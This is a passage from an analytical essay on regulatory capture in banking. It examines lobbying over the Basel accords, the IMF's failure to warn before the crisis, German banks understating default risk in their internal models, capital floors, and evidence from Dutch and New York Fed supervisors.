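Lall and Young can both be right about how much the banks won, because large banks could have lost many arguments and still won the ones worth the most money. Lall relies on internal ratings, the trading book (the assets a bank holds to trade) and securitisation, which he chose because the Committee missed its aims there. Young set out to explain why lobbying campaigns succeed or fail, so he also had to look at failures.

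Lall and Young disagree more seriously about causes. Lall treats early arrival as decisive under the right conditions, while Young found no single factor that decided the outcome. The dispute over internal ratings suggests a way to reconcile them. Small banks objected to the large banks' position only after the Committee had made its choice, so arriving early may have helped the large banks because no other bank was there yet to contradict them.

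Lobbying could also plausibly make rules stricter, because banks often want tougher rules for their rivals. During the Basel III talks, for instance, small banks supported a compulsory extra capital requirement for the largest ones. They did not get it in that form, so the example shows why banks might lobby for stricter rules but does not confirm Young's finding.

Roman Goldbach, in a 2015 article in the *Review of International Political Economy*, tried to measure influence on Basel II by comparing what nine groups of actors wanted with what the accord contained. A group scored 1 on an issue if it supported something that ended up in the accord. It scored −1 if it promoted something the accord left out or opposed something the accord included, and 0 if it was neutral. For the three groups that made the most proposals, he reports the following counts:

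| Group | Proposals in the accord | Proposals rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| US regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Transnational banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

The percentages are calculated from his counts, and he does not specify whether these cover the whole negotiation or one stage of it. Even so, they fit Young's account better than one in which transnational banks dictated the accord. They can't settle the matter, because they count every proposal equally, although internal ratings mattered far more than most. A group can also score well by asking for what the Committee would have done anyway.

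Goldbach concludes that two kinds of coalition shaped Basel II at the same time. In one, politicians and firms from the same country defended national interests. In the other, regulators and internationally active firms worked together for common rules. He also finds that latecomers could still succeed if they raised enough alarm at home, because the Committee needed unanimity and one reluctant member could hold up the rest. This qualifies Lall's claim that latecomers had almost no chance.

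### Whose banks did regulators defend?

Four economists in Frankfurt, Singapore and the United States pursued the national side of this in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) studied all 30 issues on which the Committee had published proposals for Basel II and Basel III. They took the positions of regulators from five countries and the European Union mainly from leaks to *Risk.net*, a trade publication, and supplemented these with speeches, parliamentary papers and news reports. They then compared each position with the public comments of the largest bank in the same country, its "national champion". Their counts divide as follows:

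| Position of the national champion | Regulator opposed the rule | Regulator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed it more than foreign champions did | 28 | 8 |
| Opposed it, as foreign champions did equally | 8 | 75 |
| Did not oppose it | 0 | 53 |

No regulator opposed a rule that its own champion accepted, but regulators went against their champion in 83 of the 119 cases where it objected. After allowing for differences between countries and issues, Haselmann and colleagues estimate that each step up in the champion's opposition, on a five-point scale, made the regulator 30 per cent more likely to oppose the rule. The figure was 45 per cent when the rule would hurt the home champion more than its foreign rivals. When the rule affected all the champions alike, the increase was small and could have been due to chance.

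Regulators opposed only about 10 per cent of the rules that every large bank condemned, compared with 78 per cent of the rules that hit their own national champion hardest. This counts against a simple version of cognitive capture, because regulators who had adopted the bankers' view of risk should have been most worried by the first group. Protecting a national firm explains this better than a shared belief about banking does.

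Small banks' views, however, made no difference to regulators, who supported the champion just as much where it mattered less to the economy. This support was strongest among officials who had worked at large banks, which could reflect loyalty, career hopes or a banker's way of thinking.

Individual officials could change position quickly. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, the head of banking supervision at Germany's central bank, called output floors "a reasonable approach". These floors limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. A year later he wanted the Committee to drop them, and began his argument with "From a German perspective". He may have changed his mind about the floors, but the phrase fits someone negotiating for a country.

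The data have a serious weakness because the Committee has never held a formal vote. The "voting records" are positions that officials expressed or journalists reported, and when Haselmann and colleagues found nothing on a regulator's position, they recorded the regulator as not opposed. If journalists were more likely to notice a regulator's resistance when a big bank was also complaining loudly, the link between the two would look stronger than it was. Haselmann and colleagues also found that the Committee had weakened, delayed or abandoned 11 of the 30 proposals, more often when a proposal would have hurt some countries' champions more than others. That fits a body that needs everyone's agreement, whatever its members privately believe about risk.

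### The IMF before the crisis

The IMF reviews its members' economies and is supposed to warn them of danger. Its Independent Evaluation Office (2011) examined the years 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* and found that the IMF had praised the United States for its light regulation of finance and recommended the American and British approaches to other countries. In 2006 the IMF told Germany that its banks needed to become more profitable and innovative. In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, the IMF expected a weaker housing market to do little harm to the financial sector.

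To find out why, the Independent Evaluation Office read internal and published papers and interviewed IMF staff, board members, national officials and private financial organisations. It compared these sources and discarded unusual views unless it found more evidence for them. This is a sensible way to establish facts, but it could make the staff look more united than they were.

The Independent Evaluation Office gives groupthink as one explanation, meaning the tendency of similar, close-knit people to reason from the same assumptions without questioning them. Most IMF economists specialized in the economy as a whole, and they believed that market discipline and self-regulation would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble. Another explanation, which the office qualifies with "perhaps", is "intellectual capture". Staff felt uncomfortable challenging the authorities of advanced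 countries, who had better access to banking data and employed many highly qualified economists. The staff were "sometimes in awe of" the authorities' reputation and expertise.

The IMF had therefore deferred to governments and central banks, and any influence banks had on it was indirect. This still resembles cognitive capture, because the IMF relied for information on the governments it oversees. If Buiter was right that the Federal Reserve had absorbed Wall Street's outlook, IMF economists who trusted the Fed could have picked it up without any contact with bankers. The evaluators found that the IMF's views typically paralleled the Fed's, but did not investigate where the Fed's views had come from.

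Some people inside the IMF dissented. Raghuram Rajan, whose 2005 warning American officials had dismissed, was the Fund's own chief economist at the time, but his concerns did not influence its work programme or its main reports. The most common explanation the evaluators heard was that staff thought such a crisis improbable because they regarded financial markets as inherently stable. The IMF also published a 2006 report concluding that financial innovation was making banks more resilient, even though most internal reviewers and many board members doubted that conclusion.

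Some staff kept their doubts to themselves. Several senior people told the evaluators that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", and others felt limited in how much they could criticise the largest member countries. An economist who hides her doubts for such reasons has not been cognitively captured, even if her report reads the same as one by a colleague who has none.

The IMF's confidential briefings help to distinguish yielding to banks' lobbying from sharing their beliefs. In restricted board sessions, staff had less need to reassure markets or spare a government embarrassment, yet they gave much the same optimistic view as in public. This suggests that many of them believed it, although the board represents the member governments and staff still had careers to protect.

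On the other hand, a single unit covered both Britain and Ireland, and it warned Ireland but not Britain that an overheated property market could endanger its banks. A general faith in modern finance should have led the unit to give both countries the same advice. The difference looks more like deference to a powerful country with a prestigious central bank, or reluctance to offend it.

### What the IMF's staff disputed

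Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then the managing director, broadly accepted the recommendations. In a statement that the IMF (2011) published with the evaluation, he called the failure to warn "a humbling fact" and proposed letting outside experts, including known dissenters, comment on staff reports.

IMF staff were less accommodating in their reply, writing that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had considered the dissenters' arguments but wrongly judged the mainstream evidence to be stronger. They pointed out that the great majority of financial experts elsewhere, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too, and that the people the evaluators praised for their foresight were mostly economists with doctorates from American and British universities, much like the staff themselves. If the whole profession shared the mistake, IMF economists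 may have picked it up in graduate school rather than through contact with the Fed or the Bank of England.

The evaluators and staff also disagreed about whether missing data was a core cause. The evaluators thought it was not, because staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth and borrowing. In their view, teams usually received the information they asked for, and would have struggled to use more without a better theory of how finance affects the economy. Staff attributed much of the damage to their dependence on national supervisors, who had resisted sharing what they knew. They said they had lacked crucial facts about risks outside banks' balance sheets and the links between institutions.

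The interviews are hard to interpret because both sides were describing their reasoning after the crash. People who failed to foresee the crisis look better if they say that they had doubts but were afraid to voice them, or that vital figures were kept from them. Few people volunteer that they were in awe of a central bank, so remarks to that effect deserve more weight than most. A forecast or loss estimate that an official wrote before the crisis, for readers inside the institution, would be better evidence. The IMF's records of its closed briefings include such papers. The Basel Committee does not release its minutes, so researchers studying what its members believed in 2000 have to rely largely on leaks and on what those members chose to say later.

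## What happened when banks were allowed to measure their own risk?

The Basel Committee allowed banks to use their own risk models, and researchers can check how well those models worked once supervisors had approved them. Germany's central bank recorded banks' estimates of default and the defaults that followed. Estimates that helped set a bank's capital requirement were too low on average. Supervisors had therefore approved models that understated risk, though perhaps because they were unable to challenge the banks effectively rather than because the banks had persuaded them.

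### From an estimate to a capital requirement

Basel II introduced the internal ratings-based approach for large banks' loans. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, publishes the current rules. They start from four numbers for each loan: the probability of default (PD), the share of the loan the bank would lose after a default (LGD), the amount outstanding at default (EAD) and the effective maturity in years (M). In the "foundation" version the bank estimates only the PD and the rules supply the rest, while in the "advanced" version the bank estimates all four.

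For a loan to a large company, the BIS formula for the capital needed per euro lent, K, is:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − LGD × PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

The remaining symbols have these meanings:

- N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, the familiar bell curve, falls below x. G is its inverse, so G(0.999) is the point with 99.9 per cent of the curve below it, about 3.09.
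- R is the assumed correlation between borrowers, or how far they get into trouble together when the economy turns down. It equals 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)).
- b adjusts for maturity and equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)², where ln is the natural logarithm.

The term beginning with N is the chance that the borrower defaults in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. Multiplying it by LGD gives the loss in such a year. The formula then subtracts the average loss, LGD × PD, which the rules treat separately, so that capital covers only unexpected losses. The last factor raises the capital requirement for longer loans. Multiplying K by EAD gives the requirement in euros.

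Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a large company. Basel II's standard assumptions are that the bank would lose 45 per cent of the loan if the company defaulted, and that the loan has a maturity of two and a half years. The bank's model might put the company's probability of default (PD) at 0.38 per cent or at 0.27 per cent.

| Step | PD of 0.38% | PD of 0.27% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 0.219 | 0.225 |
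| Chance of default in the very bad year | 8.33% | 6.74% |
| Loss in that year | €3.75m | €3.03m |
| Less the average loss | €0.17m | €0.12m |
| Maturity factor | 1.369 | 1.416 |
| Capital required | €4.89m | €4.12m |

Basel I would have required €8 million of capital at either probability of default. Under the formula, lowering the probability by 29 per cent reduces the capital the bank needs by about €770,000, or 16 per cent. Among a thousand such companies, the two estimates differ by only about one expected default a year, so an outsider would struggle to tell which was right.

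### Two estimates for the same firm

Germany introduced the new approach in 2007 in a way that came close to an experiment. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, 45 of which applied to use their own models. These were the largest banks and made about half the loans in the sample. They moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. Before each move, the supervisor examined the portfolio's model, which the bank had to have used internally for at least three years.

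While a portfolio waited for approval, the bank still reported a PD for each borrower in it, but that PD had no effect on the bank's capital requirement. A company could therefore owe money to two banks in the same year, only one of which could lower its capital requirement by giving the company a low PD. Both banks were estimating the same probability, because loan contracts generally treat a default on one of a company's loans as a default on all of them.

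Behn and colleagues took their data from the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. For the 45 banks between 2008 and 2012, the averages were:

| Loans | PD reported by the bank | Share that defaulted within a year |
|---|---|---|
| PD did not yet affect capital | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| PD affected capital | 1.8% | 2.6% |

The banks slightly overestimated the risk of loans where doing so cost them nothing, and underestimated the risk of the others. They made these underestimates in every year of the sample, which covered a recession and a recovery, so one bad year can't explain them.

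These averages compare different borrowers, so for their main test Behn and colleagues used firms with both kinds of loan in the same year. PDs were 29 per cent lower where they affected capital. The gap narrowed to 22 per cent when they allowed for differences between banks in each year, such as one bank being generally more cautious than another. At the median PD of 0.38 per cent, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

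Supervisors held back the weaker models, which counts against the possibility that banks biased the comparison by moving their most flattering portfolios first. The approved models were somewhat better at distinguishing firms that later defaulted from those that did not, so they should have produced more accurate default probabilities. Behn and colleagues also found that, among loans already under the new approach, banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a lower requirement, gave the same firm a lower default probability in the same year than banks with more capital did.

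### How much capital was missing?

Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by reported probability of default, then used actual default rates to recalculate the capital for the unsecured part of each group.

| Reported PD | Capital using reported PDs | Capital using actual defaults | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €10.8bn | €35.1bn | €24.4bn |
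| 0.1% to 0.4% | €5.8bn | €11.5bn | €5.7bn |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €8.0bn | €11.4bn | €3.4bn |
| Above 1.1% | €21.1bn | €22.3bn | €1.2bn |
| All loans | €45.6bn | €80.3bn | €34.7bn |

The total shortfall was 76 per cent of the capital required on the reported PDs. This is much larger than the 12.5 to 17.5 per cent above because, under the formula, required capital rises fastest with PD for the safest borrowers. In the lowest group, banks reported an average PD of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent of the loans defaulted. The reported PD required €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending, whereas the actual default rate implied €6.10.

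Behn and colleagues call the €34.7 billion figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it is less reliable than the comparison of loans to the same firm. About 70 per cent of it comes from the group of loans with the lowest reported PDs. Some firms are in that group because their PDs were too low by chance, so even an unbiased but imprecise model would appear to understate risk most there. But chance would not explain why the average PD across all these loans was too low, or why the same banks' other loans showed no such bias.

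The missing capital also shifted lending towards banks that adopted the new approach, which increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to those that did not. Behn and colleagues show that the rules failed in their stated aim of matching capital to risk, and that the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage, gained market share from smaller ones. They do not claim that the country was worse off overall, and some borrowers presumably benefited.

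### Did the banks know?

Behn and colleagues found that banks charged higher interest on loans where the PD affected capital, an average of 8.8 per cent compared with 7.9 per cent on the others. For the same firm in the same year, the gap was one to two percentage points. If the banks had believed these borrowers were unusually safe, they should have been willing to lend to them at lower rates. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks were aware of the risk but left it out of the PDs they reported.

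This is suggestive, but it is the weakest part of their evidence. The register did not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and firms' accounts, and the comparison within firms uses only 1,677 observations. They allowed for each loan's size, its collateral and whether the bank was the firm's main lender, but a firm might still have paid a higher rate because a loan was riskier in some way the data did not capture.

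The error was concentrated in new lending. Estimated probabilities of default (PDs) for existing borrowers hardly moved when their portfolio switched to the new approach. But for loans made in the year after the reform, PDs understated 2009 default rates by 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before it, and 2010 default rates by about one point more. Loans still under the old approach showed no such change.

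A probability of default (PD) model depends mainly on a company's accounts, but can also include judgements about the quality of its managers or its competitive position. A loan officer who leaves out a doubt about the managers lowers the PD without changing the model. Behn and colleagues think something like this happened, but they explicitly do not allege outright fraud.

They also consider a "winner's curse", which could make new loans look too safe even if every bank reported honestly. When several banks compete for a borrower, each with a slightly different model, the one with the most optimistic model is the most likely to make the loan. The register then records that bank's PD but not the more cautious estimates of the banks that lost. This explanation fits the finding about new lending well, but the higher interest rates count against it, since an optimistic bank should win business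 by charging less.

Another possibility is that the rules made the models too rigid. Banks had to keep to the approved model, and a supervisor might object if they overrode its results too often, but they could change interest rates freely. If rigidity were the cause, banks with more discretion should have done better. Yet capital requirements tended to be lower and losses higher under the advanced version, where banks estimate more of the inputs, than under the foundation version. Behn and colleagues had too little data to test this difference properly, but it suggests that rigidity was not the cause.

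### Evidence from outside Germany

Behn and colleagues cite similar results from studies in other settings. In a 2014 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matthew Plosser and João Santos used American syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Each bank estimates the borrower's PD separately, so differences between the estimates can't come from having lent to different companies. Banks with less capital gave lower PDs, and the difference could reach one percentage point across a whole portfolio. Their estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests that they were less informative as well as more optimistic.

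A bank's daily trading losses should exceed the limit set by its value-at-risk model only two or three times a year, and many more breaches than that suggest the bank has understated its risk. In a 2017 article in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that a fall in a bank's equity led to substantially more breaches in the following quarter, especially when the whole financial system was under strain.

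Supervisors can see these breaches within days, whereas an error in an estimated probability of default may take years to show. The Basel rules also penalize repeated breaches. A bank's capital requirement is its risk figure multiplied by at least three, and the multiplier rises from the fifth breach in a year until it reaches four at the tenth. Banks still understated their risk, so quick feedback and a known penalty were not enough to remove the incentive to do so.

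In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed about how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent, the choice of estimates could move the reported ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, though the effect was smaller for most banks. In a sample of over 100 banks, the Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights to real differences in what the banks held.

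These figures give less support to a charge of bias than the German ones, because the Committee compared banks with one another, while Behn and colleagues could compare banks' estimates with actual defaults. A bank two points away from the benchmark might be too cautious, and some of the disagreement came from national supervisors applying the rules differently. Still, the Committee's exercise shows that a bank's capital ratio depended partly on whose model it used, which a supervisor looking at one bank at a time could easily miss.

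### Outmatched or persuaded?

Behn and colleagues ask whether German supervisors missed the understatement because they were captured or because they were naïve. Large banks gained the most from the reform, which supports the capture explanation. But among banks using the new approach, the larger ones understated PDs less, although they would have been best placed to influence a supervisor. Behn and colleagues say that they have no evidence of capture and that a naïve supervisor would explain their results equally well.

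A competent official could have missed the problem for statistical reasons alone. Suppose she reviews a portfolio of 200 loans with an average probability of default of 1.8 per cent, so the model predicts three or four defaults a year. If the true rate is 2.6 per cent, she will typically see about five. But even if the model were right, five or more loans would default in over a quarter of years. She would need many years of data to be confident that the model was wrong, and if the economy slowed in the meantime, the bank could reasonably blame the slowdown.

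Behn and colleagues pooled nearly 238,000 yearly observations of loans under the new approach from 45 banks. German supervisors had hundreds of models to check, assessed them one at a time, and could not see the interest rates on the loans. However, the estimated default probabilities and the actual defaults were in the central bank's register, so officials could have pooled them as the researchers later did. By the end of the period, officials no longer depended on the banks for evidence that the models were failing, even if they still depended on them for the models.

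An official who fails to run such a test may trust the banks too much, lack the time, or not have thought of it. McCarty's cautious agency, which stays close to the firm's practice because it can't tell whether an alternative would be better, would also approve these models without trusting them. The supervisors' written assessments from the time of approval would help separate these possibilities. If supervisors explained away a run of bad results, that would point to a change in beliefs, but complaints about the backlog would not.

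Alternatively, supervisors may have known about the understatement and tolerated it, to ease banks into the new system or encourage lending. Behn and colleagues doubt this because regulators later treated the problem as unwelcome news. In 2014 Jens Weidmann, then head of the German central bank, said that "the flaws of the risk-based approach need to be addressed". In 2017 the European Central Bank, which had by then taken over supervising many of these banks, began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

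By Kwak's test of asking what would change an official's mind, this response suggests correctable error more than capture. It is weaker evidence about the officials who approved the models in 2007, because the review followed a financial crisis and a different institution led it. Regulators may also have become tougher because the public expected it after the crisis, whatever they thought of the models.

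More staff would help supervisors check the models, but Behn and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem. They expect even models built by supervisors, like those some authorities use in stress tests, to deteriorate once capital requirements depend on them. Banks would learn which loans' risk a model underestimates and make more of those loans. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

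### Limits that do not depend on the model

Regulators responded by limiting how much a model can reduce a bank's capital requirement. The simplest limit is a minimum for the model's inputs. Under the current BIS standard, a bank may not enter a probability of default (PD) below 0.05 per cent for a corporate borrower, however safe its model rates the firm. This minimum would have done little in Germany, where even the group with the lowest PDs averaged 0.06 per cent.

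The leverage ratio, which Basel III added after the crisis, does not depend on risk. It requires a bank to hold high-quality capital, known as Tier 1, worth at least 3 per cent of its total exposures. For the €100 million loan, that means €3 million at any PD, which is less than the formula requires in either version of the example. For the safest-looking German loans, however, the formula required only €1.90 per €100, so the leverage ratio would have required more.

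The leverage ratio ignores risk, so, like Basel I, it lets a bank move into riskier lending without holding more capital. Regulators therefore use it alongside the risk-based rules, as a check on them.

The output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, limits how far a bank can reduce its risk-weighted assets by using its own models. The bank calculates the total with its models, then again with the standard weights set by regulators, and the figure it uses must be at least 72.5 per cent of the second total. The standard weight for a loan to a company without a credit rating is generally 100 per cent. If a bank held only loans like the one in the example, the floor would require capital of 8 per cent of €72.5 million, or €5.8 million, for each. That exceeds both €4.89 million and €4.12 million, so the bank would gain nothing by lowering the PD from 0.38 to 0.27 per cent.

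The floor applies to the bank as a whole, so a bank whose models save little capital on many of its assets can still benefit from low estimates of default probability on the rest. The floor also penalises a bank whose borrowers are safer than the standard weights assume. This gives the bank a reason to look for riskier customers, which internal models were supposed to prevent.

### Where the limits stand in late 2026

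Governments have adopted the leverage ratio more readily than the output floor.

| | Output floor | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025; 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | 3%, binding since 2021, with an extra margin for the most important banks |
| UK | Due to start in January 2027, reaching 72.5% in 2030 | 3.25%, leaving out deposits at the central bank |
| US | No 72.5% floor; large banks must meet the stricter of two calculations until new rules take effect | 3% for the largest banks, with an extra margin that regulators reduced in 2025 |

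The EU has weakened its floor for companies without a credit rating, which include most European firms. Until the end of 2032, a bank may give such a company a standard weight of 65 per cent instead of 100 when calculating the floor, provided the bank itself estimates the company's PD at 0.5 per cent or less, so the floor depends partly on the model it is meant to limit. For the loan in the example, the full floor would then require about €3.8 million instead of €5.8 million. That is below what the formula gives at either PD, so the bank could again reduce its required capital by lowering its estimate.

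The United States has long had a stricter limit in one respect. Its largest banks must calculate their requirements under both the model-based rules and a standard method and meet whichever is more demanding, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A model can therefore raise a bank's requirement but can't lower it below the standard one. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed replacing both calculations with a single standardised one for these banks.

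Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* explains that the plan would end the use of internal models for credit risk but keep them for market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets. The agencies also departed from the Basel standard by declining to apply an output floor to market risk. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's Reuters report *Bowman* (2026).

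The 2026 proposal would make American regulators less dependent on banks' models, but it would also lower capital requirements, by about 4.8 per cent for the largest global banks, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). An earlier proposal, in 2023, would have raised requirements for the largest banks by about 19 per cent. The industry ran a coordinated campaign against it, and regulators received more than 350 comment letters. Michael Barr, who had championed the 2023 plan, cast the only vote against the new one on the Federal Reserve's board and warned that it could make banks less resilient.

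The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, welcomes the reduction. It argues that markets judge a bank's risk faster and better than any committee of regulators, so a standard formula only moves the guesswork elsewhere. But deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout give a bank's lenders less reason to worry about its risks, which is the usual case for capital rules. Neither argument depends on regulators having adopted the banks' view of risk. The change of direction came after Bowman replaced Barr, which suggests that new leadership with different priorities mattered more than any gradual shift in what the agency's staff believed.

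## Do supervisors who come from banks, or work inside them, judge banks differently?

A Dutch survey found that supervisors who used to work in finance identify with the industry slightly more than their colleagues, but it did not test whether they treat banks more leniently. At the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, staff complained that examiners who worked inside the big banks were too deferential. But in the best-known dispute there, the tougher of the two officials had come from banking. Research on officials who leave for the industry gives only limited support to the idea that they are lenient because they hope to get a job there.

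### A survey of Dutch supervisors

In the Netherlands, the central bank checks that financial firms are sound, and a separate authority checks how they treat their customers. About half of the country's supervisors came from the industry. For *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) sent an anonymous questionnaire to all supervisors of financial firms at both authorities and analysed 254 replies. Both researchers worked at the central bank.

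The researchers used six statements to measure how strongly supervisors identified with finance, adapting them from a scale psychologists had designed to measure how strongly graduates identified with their old universities. One statement was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Another was about usually saying "we" rather than "they" when talking about the sector. Supervisors rated their agreement from 1 to 7. The average was 3.2, below the midpoint of 4, so the typical supervisor did not feel like a member of the industry.

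Respondents had spent an average of 4.9 years in finance before becoming supervisors. Those with longer careers there identified with the industry more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so years in finance account for about 3 per cent of the differences in identification. It is also unclear whether working in finance produced the attachment, since people who like the industry may choose to work in it and stay longer.

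Veltrop and de Haan then asked supervisors to rate their own performance as their boss would, on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". These ratings had almost no correlation with identification with finance (−0.05). But among people who identified equally strongly with their profession as supervisors, a rise of one standard deviation in identification with finance went with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in self-rated performance. The simple correlation hid this link because people who identified with finance also tended to identify with their profession, and those who identified with their profession rated their work more highly.

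More years in finance went with more identification, and more identification went with a lower rating. Together, these two steps give an indirect effect of −0.03 points for each additional 6.4 years in finance. Veltrop and de Haan give the 95 per cent interval as −0.07 to −0.02 in their text and −0.07 to −0.01 in their results table. Both intervals exclude zero, but the effect is only a few hundredths of a point on a seven-point scale.

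The indirect effect also depended on how strongly supervisors identified with their profession. It was −0.07 among those who identified weakly, but only −0.01 among those who identified strongly, which could have been due to chance. Veltrop and de Haan conclude that authorities should build up supervisors' pride in their profession, which seems more practical than keeping them away from bankers.

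The main weakness is that the study infers leniency from performance. Veltrop and de Haan write that former bankers "are more lenient", but they never asked supervisors about a decision on a bank or gave them all the same file to judge. A supervisor might expect a poor mark from her boss because she misses deadlines, or because she is too tough for a boss who wants to avoid conflict. The ratings were also high, averaging 6.1 out of 7, and correlated only weakly (0.17) with the formal annual evaluations that respondents reported.

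Veltrop and de Haan write that identification with finance does not change with years spent as a supervisor, but in their own regressions on the survey data, longer-serving supervisors identified with it slightly more, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Supervisors who gradually absorbed the industry's outlook would produce this pattern. But the survey questioned everyone only once, so the pattern could equally arise if supervisors who identified weakly with finance tended to leave early.

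For evidence on decisions, Veltrop and de Haan cite a 1986 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Cohen on the US Federal Communications Commission. Using data from 1955 to 1974, Cohen found that commissioners who had worked in the industry supported its interests more than their colleagues did, throughout their time in office. But presidents choose the commissioners, and one who wants light regulation may pick industry veterans who already favour it. The same doubt applies to the Basel research's finding that regulators who had worked at large banks were the most likely to side with their country's biggest bank.

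### Deference at the New York Fed

The New York Fed supervises several of the largest American banks and keeps teams of examiners in the banks' offices. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and a former banker, to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim worked with eight senior staff and interviewed dozens of employees. His 27-page report was confidential until an official inquiry into the crisis released it in 2011. Hardly anyone noticed, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica.

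Beim reported that several people thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had therefore been slower to find problems and follow them up. One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. Three weeks is little time to absorb a bank's view, so the manager had probably noticed a habit that was already there.

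The report also allows a rough comparison between examiners who worked inside a bank and those who did not. Before the crisis, "relationship managers" sat permanently in each bank and called in risk specialists from outside when they needed a detailed examination. Some examiners complained that the relationship managers were too deferential to the bank's management, and risk specialists often felt that the relationship managers controlled access to it. These complaints are consistent with the idea that working inside a bank softens an examiner's judgement, but some of them came from a rival group, and the relationship managers had a different job, which required the bank's cooperation every day.

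Much of what Beim found concerned the Fed's own hierarchy. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers insisted on a consensus that weakened the findings. This still benefits the bank, but it is not cognitive capture, and neither was the silence of the IMF economists who feared for their careers.

Beim returned to the subject in November 2014 at a hearing that the US Senate published as *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015). He agreed with a senator's summary of what he considered a weak form of capture, in which examiners worry about how their superiors will treat them and may hope for a better-paid job at a bank. Examiners also need insight, not just figures, and insight is hard to get from people they are fighting with. Beim had seen this need as a banker, when regulators came to him to learn what a swap was (a contract to exchange one stream of payments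 for another). Even after he explained it, they had only an elementary understanding.

The subcommittee's chairman, Sherrod Brown, quoted a Fed supervisor as saying it was difficult to challenge the country's largest bank while it was earning $4 billion to $5 billion a quarter. The supervisor may have taken the profits as proof that the bank knew what it was doing, or may have had doubts but seen no hope of winning the argument.

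### The Segarra recordings

After Beim's report, the New York Fed hired more specialists and stationed them inside the banks. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with the rules, including at Citigroup and Société Générale. She joined the team at Goldman Sachs in the autumn of 2011 and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. The Fed fired her after seven months. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* broadcast parts of the recordings in 2014.

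The head of the team, Michael Silva, had joined the New York Fed in 1992 but had never been an examiner. In January 2012 Goldman told the team about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander, which was under pressure to show that it had enough capital. For a fee that Silva put at $40 million, Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years and then return them. Santander would need less capital while Goldman held the shares. Silva called the deal "legal but shady" and told his team that it was window dressing.

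Silva did not share Goldman's view of the deal, but he did little to oppose it. He told Segarra, "reined me in" was what the Fed's general counsel had done, because the counsel did not want the Fed to claim powers it lacked. The agreement contained a clause that seemed to require the Fed's non-objection, which Silva had never given. When a Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's benefit, the examiners moved on. Afterwards one of them worried that they had pushed too hard and might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. He suggested telling the bank not to mistake the examiners' "inquisitiveness" for criticism.

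That examiner was thinking about his access to information, even though the law already required Goldman to answer the Fed's questions. His remark is good evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show what he thought of the deal. The lawyers' caution was also defensible. Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked at the Senate hearing whether a regulator should be able to stop a bank from doing something that the rules allow. Segarra thought the team was too focused on vague questions of propriety. She wanted to know whether Goldman had carried out the money-laundering checks that Fed guidance called for, but her colleagues ignored her when she raised this at a meeting.

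Segarra's main task was to examine how Goldman handled conflicts of interest. She concluded that it lacked the firm-wide policy that Fed guidance required. One Goldman executive had told the examiners there was "no one policy per se", and another said the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. Silva then learned that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. In a 40-minute meeting, he and his deputy pressed Segarra to drop her claim that there was no policy. She refused, and a week later he dismissed her. Two compliance experts, both former bank examiners, told ProPublica that the code would not meet the Fed's standard.

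The full account makes Silva look less clearly like Goldman's advocate than the extracts in ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* do. Silva proposed saying that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but needed to improve it dramatically, which Goldman is unlikely to have wanted. He also complained that the Fed's lawyers had stopped taking him seriously after he insisted that the Santander deal was fraudulent, and he feared losing again if Segarra overstated her case. On this reading, he was trying to get his own institution to accept a criticism of Goldman.

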